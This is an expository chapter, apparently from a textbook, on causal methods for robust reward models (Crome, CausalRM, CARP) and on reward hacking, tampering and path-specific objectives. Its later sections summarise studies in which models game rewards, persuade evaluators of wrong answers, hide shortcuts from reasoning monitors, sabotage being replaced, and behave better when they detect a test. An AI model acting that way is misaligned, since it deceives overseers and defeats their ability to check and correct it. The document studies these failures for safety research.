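The reward model of a chatbot is a convenient place to apply an intended graph, because it learns from comparisons between answers and a developer can add comparisons of their own. Each entry in the usual training data consists of a prompt Q, two answers, and a record of which answer a person (or another language model) preferred. The reward model gives every answer a score s. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, converts the gap between two scores into a probability:

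$$P(A_1\succ A_2\mid Q)=\sigma\big(s(Q,A_1)-s(Q,A_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that scores 2 points higher than the other is preferred 88% of the time. Training minimizes the sum of −log σ(Δ) over all pairs, where Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.

This loss explains why reward models give credit to length and other correlates of preference. If the longer answer is preferred in 70% of pairs, a reward model whose only input is length minimizes the loss by scoring the longer answer higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Real reward models take the whole text as input, but a proof's correctness is harder to detect than its length, so length may still get some of the credit. This can happen even if people didn't want longer answers. Thorough answers tend to be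 longer, a model that writes good answers may also use more bullet points, and a confident tone may sway the raters themselves.

### Crome: adding edited answers

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* introduced Crome, a method that adds edited answers to the training data. Its graph divides the attributes of an answer A into two groups. Causal attributes C(A), such as accuracy and relevance, have arrows into the true reward R*. Spurious attributes SP(A), such as length and formatting, do not, so

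$$R^*\perp SP(A)\mid Q,\,C(A)$$

Unobserved habits of whoever wrote the answer can affect both groups, which is one way a spurious attribute becomes a correlate of the reward. Crome's developers assume that the relation between the causal attributes and the reward would survive a change of raters or of answer-writing model. Their method needs a list of the causes but no list of the correlates. It has five steps:

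1. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads a question and its two answers and names five attributes that matter for rating answers to that question. For each attribute, it lists things in an answer that would strengthen or weaken it.
2. The same model rewrites the preferred answer to be worse in one attribute, or the rejected answer to be better in one, with instructions to leave everything else alone. Each rewrite forms a new pair with the answer it came from, and the better version counts as preferred.
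3. A language model compares the two versions and rejects the edit if the change is too slight or affects other attributes.
4. To make ties, the developers take two answers to one question and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the pair gets the label "tie".
5. A reward model trained only on the original data scores the new pairs. The developers keep the pairs on which its predicted probability misses the label by more than 0.2, and train the final reward model on these and the original pairs.

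The original data were about 60,000 pairs from a public collection called UltraFeedback, and the final training set was about 3.5 times as large. The final model minimizes

$$-\sum_{\text{preferences}}\log\sigma(\Delta)\;-\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

with λ = 1. Each tie contributes least when the two scores are equal. (The published formula has an extra minus sign in the second sum, which would push tied answers apart, but the accompanying text makes the aim clear.)

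### One pair and two edits

Suppose someone asks how many legs a spider has. The preferred answer is a long paragraph that correctly says eight, and the rejected answer is a single line that says six. A simple reward model gives an answer *a* points for being correct and *b* points for being long, and both values start at zero. The model's prediction for this pair depends only on *a* + *b*, so training raises the two equally. Once *a* = *b* = 1, the model predicts the recorded preference with 88% probability, but it gives a short correct answer the same score as a long wrong one.

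Two edits of the preferred answer separate the features. The first changes "eight" to "six" and keeps the length. The second cuts the paragraph to one line but keeps "eight".

| Pair | Difference in score | Label | Effect on a | Effect on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct, short and wrong | a + b | First is better | Raises it | Raises it |
| Long and correct, long and wrong | a | First is better | Raises it | None |
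| Long and correct, short and correct | b | Tie | None | Pushes it towards 0 |

The first edit alone would not be enough, because the original pair would keep raising b. With the tie included, the two forces on b balance when b is small and positive, about 0.16 when a is 3, and this balance point shrinks as a grows.

Crome's ties are less direct than the one in the table. Its developers changed the question instead of editing an answer's length or style, because such edits can change the content too. A reward can satisfy all of these ties and still favour long answers to the right question. For example, a reward equal to relevance × (correctness + length) does this, because it is zero for every answer to an unrelated question. The developers' description allows for such a reward, since it says the ties teach that bullet points should earn reward "only if the content of the answer is relevant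 to the query". Experiments are needed to show whether the ties also reduce the reward for bullet points in relevant answers.

They also tested alternatives. In one, they rewrote the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred answer while keeping its own style, and labelled the two a tie. In another, they used paraphrases. All versions with ties were more robust than a version with only the attribute edits. Ties from unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, a standard set of answer pairs with known winners. Ties from matched content gave the best results on reWordBench, which changes those pairs in ways that should not affect which answer wins.

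### Crome's benchmark results

The main comparison used Gemma-2-9B-IT, a language model with nine billion parameters, as the base for every reward model. One baseline was a plain reward model trained on the original pairs. The other was RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs containing answers to other questions but does not edit individual attributes. The figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly by models that read both answers and pick one:

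| Test | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.6 | 75.2 | 74.0 |
| RewardBench, average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| reWordBench | 60.0 | 64.7 | 72.7 |

Crome was slightly worse than both baselines on new pairs from the training source and much better on the other two benchmarks. We would expect this pattern from a predictor that gives up useful correlates, although a half-point deficit is too small to prove that Crome does so.

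Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench varied with the set-up. It shrank from 5.3 points to 2.0 when the reward model scored each answer separately, as in the Bradley–Terry formula. In that set-up, Crome scored lower than RRM on difficult chat (65.8 against 69.2). With another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, Crome's lead was 1.1 points for models that compare answers in pairs.

### CausalRM: splitting the representation

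Crome changes the data but not the network. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* introduces CausalRM, which changes the network instead. An ordinary reward model condenses the prompt and answer into a vector h and computes the score from h with a single linear layer. In CausalRM's graph, h contains causal factors z^c and non-causal factors z^nc, both with arrows into the predicted reward. CausalRM aims to cut the arrow from z^nc.

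An encoder turns h into a z^c of 128 numbers and a z^nc of 512, and the layer that computes the reward receives only z^c. A second layer, the adversary, tries to predict the preference from z^nc, while the encoder tries to make it fail. A decoder has to reconstruct h from the two parts together, so the encoder cannot simply discard whatever is inconvenient. The whole objective is

$$\min_{\text{rest of network}}\;\max_{\text{adversary}}\;\; L_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_1L^{c}_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{rec}}+\lambda_3L^{nc}_{\text{KL}}-\lambda_4L_{\text{adv}}$$

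L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss, L_rec is the reconstruction error and L_adv is the adversary's prediction error. The two KL terms limit how much information each part can hold.

CausalRM predicted preferences somewhat better than its baselines. On pairs of solutions to mathematics problems like those in training, it ranked 70.1% correctly, against 67.9% for a standard reward model and 68.3% for the best baseline. On five other sets of mathematics problems, it ranked 85.6% correctly, against 83.0% for the standard model. On dialogue data sets it was not trained on, it ranked 62.3% correctly, against 59.7% for the standard model and 60.7% for the best baseline.

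It is less clear that z^c is causal. The training objective depends on what predicts preferences, not on what causes them. If people usually prefer long answers, the adversary can use length to predict preferences, so training pushes the encoder to remove length from z^nc, and L_pref pushes it to put length into z^c. CausalRM does come with a proof that the true causal factors can be recovered up to an invertible transformation. But the theorem assumes that the data come from several environments, that the spurious factors vary between them, and that z^c has the same distribution in all of them. The training objective contains no term for environments, so the theorem does not apply to the trained model as it stands.

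Editing answers provides better evidence. The boxed final answer largely determines whether a mathematics solution should earn a reward. When the developers replaced correct final answers with wrong ones and left the working unchanged, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases and the standard model's in 65.0%. When they replaced wrong answers with correct ones, CausalRM's score rose in 86.6% of cases and the standard model's in 63.7%. By this measure, CausalRM is more sensitive to the intended cause, though about one edit in seven still failed to move its score in the right direction.

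### CARP: predicting the prompt from the answer

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CARP, a method that tries to make the reward depend more on the intention W contained in the prompt. In the paper's causal graph, the answer depends on W and on artifacts Z, such as wordiness or flattery, that are independent of the prompt.

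The idea is that an answer which addresses a prompt should allow a reader to guess the prompt. Lu and colleagues collected four answers to each of 20,000 prompts. They converted each answer into a sparse vector u, using a network that represents text by a small number of active features, and trained a linear decoder to predict the prompt's own internal representation x from u. With four answers in different styles to the same prompt, the features they share are more likely to reflect the intention. The error of the prediction is the semantic alignment score, for which lower is better:

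$$s(u,x)=\lVert \hat L u+\hat b-x\rVert^2$$

Training then adds the difference between the two answers' errors to the Bradley–Terry loss. With r for the reward, c for the preferred answer and r̄ for the rejected one, each pair contributes

$$-\log\sigma\big((r_c-r_{\bar r})+k\,(s_c-s_{\bar r})\big)$$

At the optimum, the expression inside σ must equal the log-odds of the recorded preference, so the learned reward equals the ordinary reward minus k times s. In effect, an answer loses points if the prompt is hard to guess from it.

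The decoder scored original answers above longer or more flattering rewrites in 87.7% of 300 cases. It scored the answers people had chosen above the ones they had rejected 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues regard this as a strength because the score adds information that the human labels do not contain. It also means that, by this measure, the chosen answers were no more on topic than the rejected ones.

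On RewardBench, where the figures below weight every pair equally, CARP's advantage depended on the size of the model:

| Base model | Plain | RRM | CARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, 2 billion parameters | 72.5 | 75.5 | 74.5 |
| Gemma-2, 9 billion parameters | 83.2 | 85.9 | 86.8 |

Lu and colleagues had to adapt RRM to a loss that does not naturally handle ties, so their comparison may understate RRM's performance. The assumption that artifacts are independent of the prompt is also doubtful for length, since the best length depends on the task.

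### Who names the causes

In Crome, the language model that names the attributes effectively specifies the intended graph, and it specifies a new one for every question. In one published example, a user asked for a table showing two potential causes of global warming, and the model listed accuracy, completeness, clarity, format and conciseness. Including format is reasonable because the user asked for a table, although format is usually the textbook example of a spurious attribute. A fixed graph with no arrow from format to reward would have been wrong for this request.

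Some of the listed causes are doubtful. A short introductory sentence counts in favour of an answer's format, while unnecessary introductory phrases count against its conciseness. Leaving out essential details is listed as improving conciseness. When the model lists what strengthens each attribute, its instructions identify the answer the raters accepted, so it can list an accidental feature of that answer as a cause.

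When a weaker open model, Gemma-3-27B-IT, named the attributes and wrote the edits, Crome's RewardBench average was 85.2 instead of 87.8. This was still ahead of RRM's 82.5, which shows that the method does not depend on one particular model. The experiments did not compare either model's list of attributes with any written by people, so they do not show that either list matches what the designer or the raters care about. A designer who already has an intended graph could supply the list and leave the other steps unchanged.

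Lu and colleagues chose to treat being on topic as a cause of quality in CARP, and that choice affected the results. If someone asks for instructions to cause harm, a good answer refuses, and a refusal may reveal little about the prompt. They therefore switch the extra term off when the preferred answer's error is much larger than the rejected one's, which affected about 7% of the training pairs. CARP still did worse than the plain model on safety (88.2 against 89.7 for the larger model, 79.1 against 83.2 for the smaller). They also warn that the score will favour an on-topic answer even if it is false. Being on topic is a cause of quality for most prompts, but a graph with only that arrow leaves out the reasons to refuse.

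CausalRM does not require anyone to name the causes. This saves work, but the designer has no list to inspect and must run tests after training to find out what z^c represents.

### Rewrites as imperfect interventions

Some of Crome's interventions change more than the intended attribute. When told to make the preferred answer in the global warming example less clear, the language model deleted an example about cleared forests and the sentence explaining that greenhouse gases trap heat. This also made the answer shorter and less complete, but it still passed the automatic check for unintended changes. The label is still correct because the edited answer is worse, but training on the pair also teaches the reward model to prefer longer answers, which is one of the preferences Crome is supposed to prevent. The format edit was much cleaner because it removed the table but kept its text.

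In Crome's theoretical analysis, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes if the edits are perfect. The proof assumes that changing a causal attribute never changes a spurious one, so it does not cover this problem. Length violates the assumption whenever a more complete answer has to be longer, and Crome's own diagrams include spurious attributes of this kind. The ties from unrelated questions are meant to deal with these attributes.

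*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much an attribute affects a reward model's score when the edits used to measure it are imperfect. A language model asked to change one attribute of a text often changes others too, for instance by making the text more formal or removing HTML tags. RATE corrects for this by rewriting the text a second time to restore the original attribute, then comparing the two rewrites. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for length and 0.3 for formality, and that any rewrite makes an informal answer formal. A long, informal answer scores 2.0. Its shortened version loses 0.5 and gains 0.3, so it scores 1.8, and the apparent effect of length is only 0.2. Lengthening the shortened version gives a long, formal answer that scores 2.3. The two rewrites differ by 0.5, the true effect of length.

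The correction works if both rewritten texts have the same side effects. If the second rewrite makes the text even more formal, some of the error remains. The correction removes only the side effects of the rewriting process, not changes that necessarily accompany the attribute. Rewriting the unclear global warming answer to be clear again would probably restore the missing explanation, so the comparison would still mix clarity with completeness.

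Lu and colleagues used rewrites in this style to test CARP. They lengthened each answer, shortened the lengthened version, and compared the two versions' scores. The plain reward model's rankings split about 25 to 75 between the versions, while CARP's split 48 to 52. They also wrote long versions that drifted off topic. The plain model scored the on-topic version higher in 50.0% of cases, and CARP did so in 64.2%. The on-topic result is less surprising because CARP trains for it directly.

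### Correlates that nobody listed

The strongest evidence on how Crome handles unlisted correlates comes from reWordBench, because Crome was not trained on any of the benchmark's transformations. These include extra quotation marks, typing errors, translation into Spanish and back, and the comment "# bad" after each line of the better of two programs. Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 transformations, in a version of the benchmark that its developers rebuilt from a published description because the original data were not available. The developers still consider it an open question whether the method can handle spurious features drastically different from anything in its training pairs.

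The test of CausalRM was harder because the correlate was present in the training data. The developers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. When exactly one answer in a pair has the phrase, that answer is the preferred one 94% of the time (0.64 out of 0.68). At test time, the phrase appeared in 30% of both preferred and rejected answers. Compared with training on clean data, the standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points to 59.2%, and CausalRM's fell by 1.7 points to 70.6%.

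The objective does not explain this success, because the phrase predicted preference very well and the objective therefore favored encoding it in z^c. Compression probably explains part of it. InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information in a single representation without splitting it, reached 66.8%, about two thirds of the way from the standard model's score to CausalRM's. Removing CausalRM's adversary lowered its score by 3.3 points, whereas removing both limits on information lowered it by 24.6. A limit on information does not distinguish causes from correlates either, so a correlate that is subtler or takes less information to represent might remain in z^c.

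The developers also compared CausalRM with methods that need to know the correlate in advance. They grouped preferred mathematics solutions by length and measured the standard deviation of the average reward across the groups. It was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.12 for a method with a separate length component, and 0.09 for the penalty from *Beyond Reward Hacking*. Unlike the tests with edited answers, this one used existing solutions. Longer solutions may belong to harder problems, so similar averages across the groups are weaker evidence that length doesn't affect the reward than a score that stays the same when someone lengthens a solution.

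### After optimization against the reward model

Best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one, is a mild form of optimization against the reward model. With N = 32, GPT-4 rated Crome's pick better than the plain reward model's for 44.8% of prompts and worse for 21.9%, with ties for the rest. Crome's advantage was smaller with N = 4 (28.1% against 13.9%), so it grew when there were more answers to choose from.

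Selection on harmful prompts had a worse outcome. The share that received a harmful answer went up with N under every reward model:

| Answers to choose from | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Crome's edits made the reward model better at ranking pairs in a safety benchmark. Choosing among more answers still made a harmful one more likely, but the likelihood rose more slowly with Crome.

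For CARP, selecting among eight answers slightly raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4, from 48.3% to 49.9%. The unadjusted rate stayed at 41.0%, and the average answer became about 3% shorter.

Only CausalRM trained a language model against its reward model, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In mathematics, the measure was the share of problems with a correct final answer, which does not depend on a judge's taste. On problems like those in training, CausalRM's policy solved 74.0%, compared with 72.5% for the best baseline policy and 67.8% for the policy trained with the standard reward model. Its predicted reward and true accuracy followed the same trend throughout training, whereas the policies trained with the other reward models lost accuracy to varying degrees. In dialogue, a language-model judge preferred the CausalRM policy's answers in 54.8% of comparisons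 with the standard model's policy, and preferred the latter's answers in 12.1%. Two other judges also favoured CausalRM's policy.

As with Tien and colleagues' robots, a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs was a poor guide to the performance of the policy trained with it. On the five other sets of mathematics problems, InfoRM ranked 82.5% of pairs correctly and the standard reward model 83.0%. After PPO, the policy trained with the standard model solved 83.1% of the problems, while the one trained with InfoRM solved 49.9%. The InfoRM policy had learned to write truncated solutions that left out the required final answer, and InfoRM kept giving them high scores.

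## When the reward's true causes are not the intended ones

An agent can model every cause of its reward correctly and still depart from the intended graph. The data-generating graph includes whatever produces the reward, such as the rater who reads a chatbot's answers, the sensor that scores a robot, or the code that scores a coding agent. An agent that models these parts accurately may find ways to earn reward that the designer did not want, which researchers call reward hacking.

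Suppose a rater's approval of an answer (R) is the sum of the answer's quality (Q) and its persuasion (P), which is how far the wording raises the rater's opinion above what the quality deserves. In the intended graph, only Q has an arrow into the utility.

| | Quality | Persuasion | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Answer 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A perfect model of approval ranks answer 2 above answer 1, although the designer prefers answer 1. In a Causal Incentives Working Group post on incentives, Ward, Everitt and colleagues give the example of a summary that sounds credible but misses key points. They contrast reward hacking with misgeneralization, where the feedback may be correct.

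### Why better learning makes it worse

A CoinRun agent that heads for the end of the level instead of the coin loses reward when the coin is elsewhere, so training on such levels corrects it. In the approval example, correcting the agent's causal model would make its behavior worse. Let w be the weight on persuasion in that model, where the true weight is 1. The agent expects 0.8 for answer 1 and 0.5 + 0.5w for answer 2, so it gives answer 1, the better one, as long as w is below 0.6. An agent that doesn't know that persuasion works (w = 0) therefore does what the designer wants. Training in which quality and persuasion vary independently would teach it the true weight, and it would switch to answer 2.

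More varied questions can't reverse this while the same rater scores the answers. On every question, an agent that picks the most approved answer gets at least as much reward as one that picks the best answer, so training never penalizes choosing by approval. Regret-based training would speed up the departure, because choosing answer 1 has an approval regret of 0.2.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compares training language models on an imperfect reward with training them on a true one, which was given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every unit test. The models trained on the imperfect reward learned to persuade evaluators even when their output was wrong. Training on the true reward had fewer such side effects, but the true reward for question answering ignored explanations, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended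 to mark the answers "unsure". A designer who wants clear explanations would need to add another arrow into the utility.

### Instrumental control incentives

A causal influence diagram can reveal the problem before training. In the approval example, the decision D is the choice of answer, with arrows to Q and P, and both have arrows into the approval. Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive in *Agent Incentives* as a counterpart to the response incentive. An instrumental control incentive concerns what the agent can gain by influencing, not what it responds to. There is such an incentive on X if, for some decision d and every optimal policy π*,

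$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}\mid \mathrm{pa}_D]\neq\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U\mid \mathrm{pa}_D]$$

Here pa_D is what the agent observes. U_{X_d} is the utility when X takes the value it would have had under d, while the agent's actual decision still affects utility as usual through every other path.

Answer 2 is the optimal decision, with an approval of 1.0. If it had answer 1's persuasion, its approval would fall to 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, so there is an incentive on persuasion. There is also an incentive on quality, because with answer 1's quality its approval would rise to 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. The designer wants only the incentive on quality.

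A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. As with response incentives, such a path makes the incentive possible but not certain. Ward and colleagues prove in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the same kind of path runs through that outcome.

Everitt and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that chooses posts to maximize clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, and the opinions influence the clicks, so the system may gain by changing the opinions. For example, an emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, so that changes in the user's opinions don't affect the reward. This fails if the model's training data already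 reflect opinions changed by earlier posts, so they suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

Improving the rater's judgement weakens the incentive but does not remove it. Ward, Everitt and colleagues consider giving the rater either a second AI system that points out errors and attempts at manipulation, or a tool for inspecting the agent's internal computations. In both cases the rater still lies on a path from the agent's behaviour to the feedback, and the agent gains an incentive to fool the second system or the tool as well. If the second system halved the effect of persuasion, the approval of answer 2 would fall to 0.75 and answer 1 would score higher. But an answer with the same quality and a persuasion of 0.7 would beat both, with an approval of 0.85.

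### Leaving a path out of the objective

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose to leave the rater's susceptibility in the world but take the path through it out of the objective. They call a variable Z delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, as a person's political beliefs might be. A path-specific objective scores each action a by

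$$U_{Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

which is the utility if Z had the value it would take under a default action ā, while a has its effects by all the other paths. With persuasion at a baseline of 0, answer 1 scores 0.8 and answer 2 scores 0.5, so the agent gives answer 1. Any other fixed baseline would produce the same choice here, because it would add the same amount to both scores.

The choice of baseline matters when Z interacts with the agent's options. In one of their examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, which it can do without penalty, and takes the short way. If the objective holds the person's position fixed on the path, pushing them gains nothing and the short way stays blocked, so the agent takes the long way. If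 the designer had fixed the position as "in the river", the agent would have headed down the short way and found it blocked.

The agent can still adapt to changes it did not seek. Farquhar and colleagues consider a version that takes a random action 10% of the time and may therefore barge into the person by accident. Once the person is in the river, the baseline for the next decision is the river, and the agent takes the short way. (Nothing in the objective gives it a reason to help the person out.)

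They suggest three ways to set the baseline. The most principled is to simulate what would happen to Z under a policy the designer trusts. If that isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how Z usually develops, or hold Z at its present value. Whichever method the designer uses, the baseline must not depend on the action being evaluated, even indirectly, or the incentive will return.

### Compared with a penalty on impact

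An impact penalty also tries to protect Z, but it does so by charging the agent for moving Z away from a baseline. Adding a third answer, with a quality of 0.85 and a persuasion of 0.1, brings out the difference:

| Objective | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Path-specific, with persuasion at 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Approval minus 0.1 × persuasion | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
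| Approval minus 2 × persuasion | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.75 |

The path-specific objective selects answer 3, which has the highest quality. The small penalty still selects the persuasive answer 2, while the large one selects answer 1 because answer 3 is slightly persuasive. Only penalties between 0.125 and 1.5 per unit of persuasion select answer 3. A designer would have to find that range, which changes with the answers available.

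A penalty also gives the agent a new reason to control Z. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that a recommender penalized for changes in a user's preferences may try to stop the user from developing new interests. They distinguish trying not to influence the preferences, as the agent does under an impact penalty, from not trying to change or preserve them at all, as under a path-specific objective.

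### What a path-specific objective costs

An agent that does not try to influence Z may influence it anyway. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who got good recommendations came back more often, and every user became more interested in whatever the system showed them. The researchers treated preferences as delicate but let the recommenders try to influence loyalty. When they evaluated the recommenders with preferences held at a baseline, preferences drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy or appreciable change in how loyalty developed.

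The drift did not stop, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if Z is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that an agent that influences Z without aiming to is unlikely to do harm. They have no general method for proving stability. Stability seems plausible for a reward function stored on a separate computer, and much less so for a user whose favourite topics are also radicalizing.

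The designer also needs a causal model of the path they want to exclude. To score answer 2 without its persuasion, they have to know how much of the approval came from persuasion. If their model removes a share c of persuasion's effect, answer 2 scores 0.5 + 0.5(1 − c), and answer 1 wins only if c is above 0.4. Any effect missing from the graph, such as the rater's liking for answers that agree with their politics, stays in the objective in full.

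Experiments cannot in general supply this model when decisions have effects over more than one step. Suppose a recommendation makes a user visit more often, which produces clicks directly and also gives later posts more chance to change the user's opinions. The path-specific objective depends on how many clicks there would be if the extra visits produced clicks directly but did not affect the user's opinions. This cannot be observed in a real user, because the extra visits either happen or they don't. A simulator can calculate it, and so can a designer who makes further assumptions about the mechanisms.

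Impact penalties need a similar model, because they too compare the actual Z with a counterfactual one. For variables such as beliefs, even measuring Z is hard. Neither method can determine which variables count as delicate, because that is an ethical judgement.

### Tampering with the scoring process

The scoring code can be a cause of the reward in the same way as the rater. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward from the observed reward:

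$$R^*_t=R(S_t;\Theta_*),\qquad R_t=R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

S_t is the state of the environment, Θ_* is the reward function the user wants, and Θ_t is the one in the computer at time t. If the agent's actions can change Θ_t, a path runs from those actions through Θ_t to its reward. An agent could also leave the reward function unchanged and tamper with its inputs, for instance by changing what a sensor records.

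Their example is a grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. Visiting the user corrects the function, and standing on certain tiles flips the sign of the reward for rocks or for diamonds. An optimal ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

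One repair is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing from a future change to the function. If the agent plans as though its current function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds as intended. But if it takes into account that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. Another repair is to evaluate plans with the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. Farquhar and colleagues show that both repairs amount to path-specific objectives, with the reward function as the delicate variable.

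These repairs rest on easily overlooked assumptions, including that the reward function affects only the agent. If other people can inspect it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The repair based on a safe policy also leaves the agent with an incentive to find out what the user wants. This is usually welcome, but Everitt, Hutter and colleagues mention that the agent could do it through forceful interrogation.

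### Models trained on flawed rewards

An agent can exploit a flawed reward without any model of the rater, because training reinforces whatever happened to score well. Testing whether a language model's choices depend on its beliefs about the grader (the automated process that scores its outputs) requires changing those beliefs. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

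They further trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The documents gave the two authorities opposing preferences because, in early experiments, models that learned what one authority preferred often inferred that the others preferred it too, so a change in behaviour didn't reveal whom the model was trying to satisfy.

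The test was a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Højmark and colleagues found the same upward trend on average across 14 coding evaluations, which tested matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks, instead of honesty. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, and they claim it only for the kinds of task they tested. A separate model that other researchers had trained to exploit its rewards shifted towards the grader's preference by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. Højmark and colleagues also doubt that a broader range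 of training tasks would remove the tendency because, as in the approval example, a model that predicts the grader correctly gets a high reward on the new tasks too.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several motivations close to reward-seeking are plausible outcomes of training for the same reason that reward-seeking is. They are all simple goals that need no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. A designer who found no sign of reward-seeking would still have to consider the others.

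Training on rewards that a program can check also seems to make models exploit flawed instructions in new situations. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a customer service agent must send every customer a link to rate its performance, and the researchers measured how much more often it omitted the link for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant.

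Every model tested exploited most of the settings at least occasionally. In four pairs of open models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning did so more often than the version without it. The relative increase ranged from 32% to 170% across the pairs, and averaged 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Some of this may reflect ability more than inclination, since the versions without this training struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to exploit them. Telling models not to use a particular exploit, or letting them give up on a task, reduced the rate substantially but not to zero.

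Other results vary more between models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Models in the Qwen family learned to exploit the rewards very slowly unless the researchers asked them to look for exploits, whereas OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models readily generalised to new exploits. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, open models consistently learned to exploit their rewards, but other kinds of misbehaviour appeared in only some tests. When the researchers added a penalty for drifting from the original model, one model learned to exploit the reward while writing reasoning about solving the problem properly.

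### A penalty that fell on the evidence

Google got a similar result by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts in effect penalized mentioning them in the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those features, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

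In the intended graph, an arrow runs from taking a shortcut to the penalty. In the data-generating graph, the route was

$$\text{shortcut}\rightarrow\text{mention in the reasoning}\rightarrow\text{penalty}$$

and a model can avoid the penalty at either step. Suppose a shortcut earns 1, honest work earns 0.6 on average, and mentioning a shortcut costs 0.7. An open shortcut is then worth 0.3, which is less than honest work, but a silent one is worth 1. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. Google gives the case as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning. Without that penalty, this path gives a model no incentive to hide a shortcut, and the reasoning remains useful as evidence.

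Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Training may have removed the habit, or the models may have learned to recognise when someone is checking. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, stating that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%, though peralice calls this quick experiment very tentative.

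## What an agent's behaviour under shift shows about its causal model

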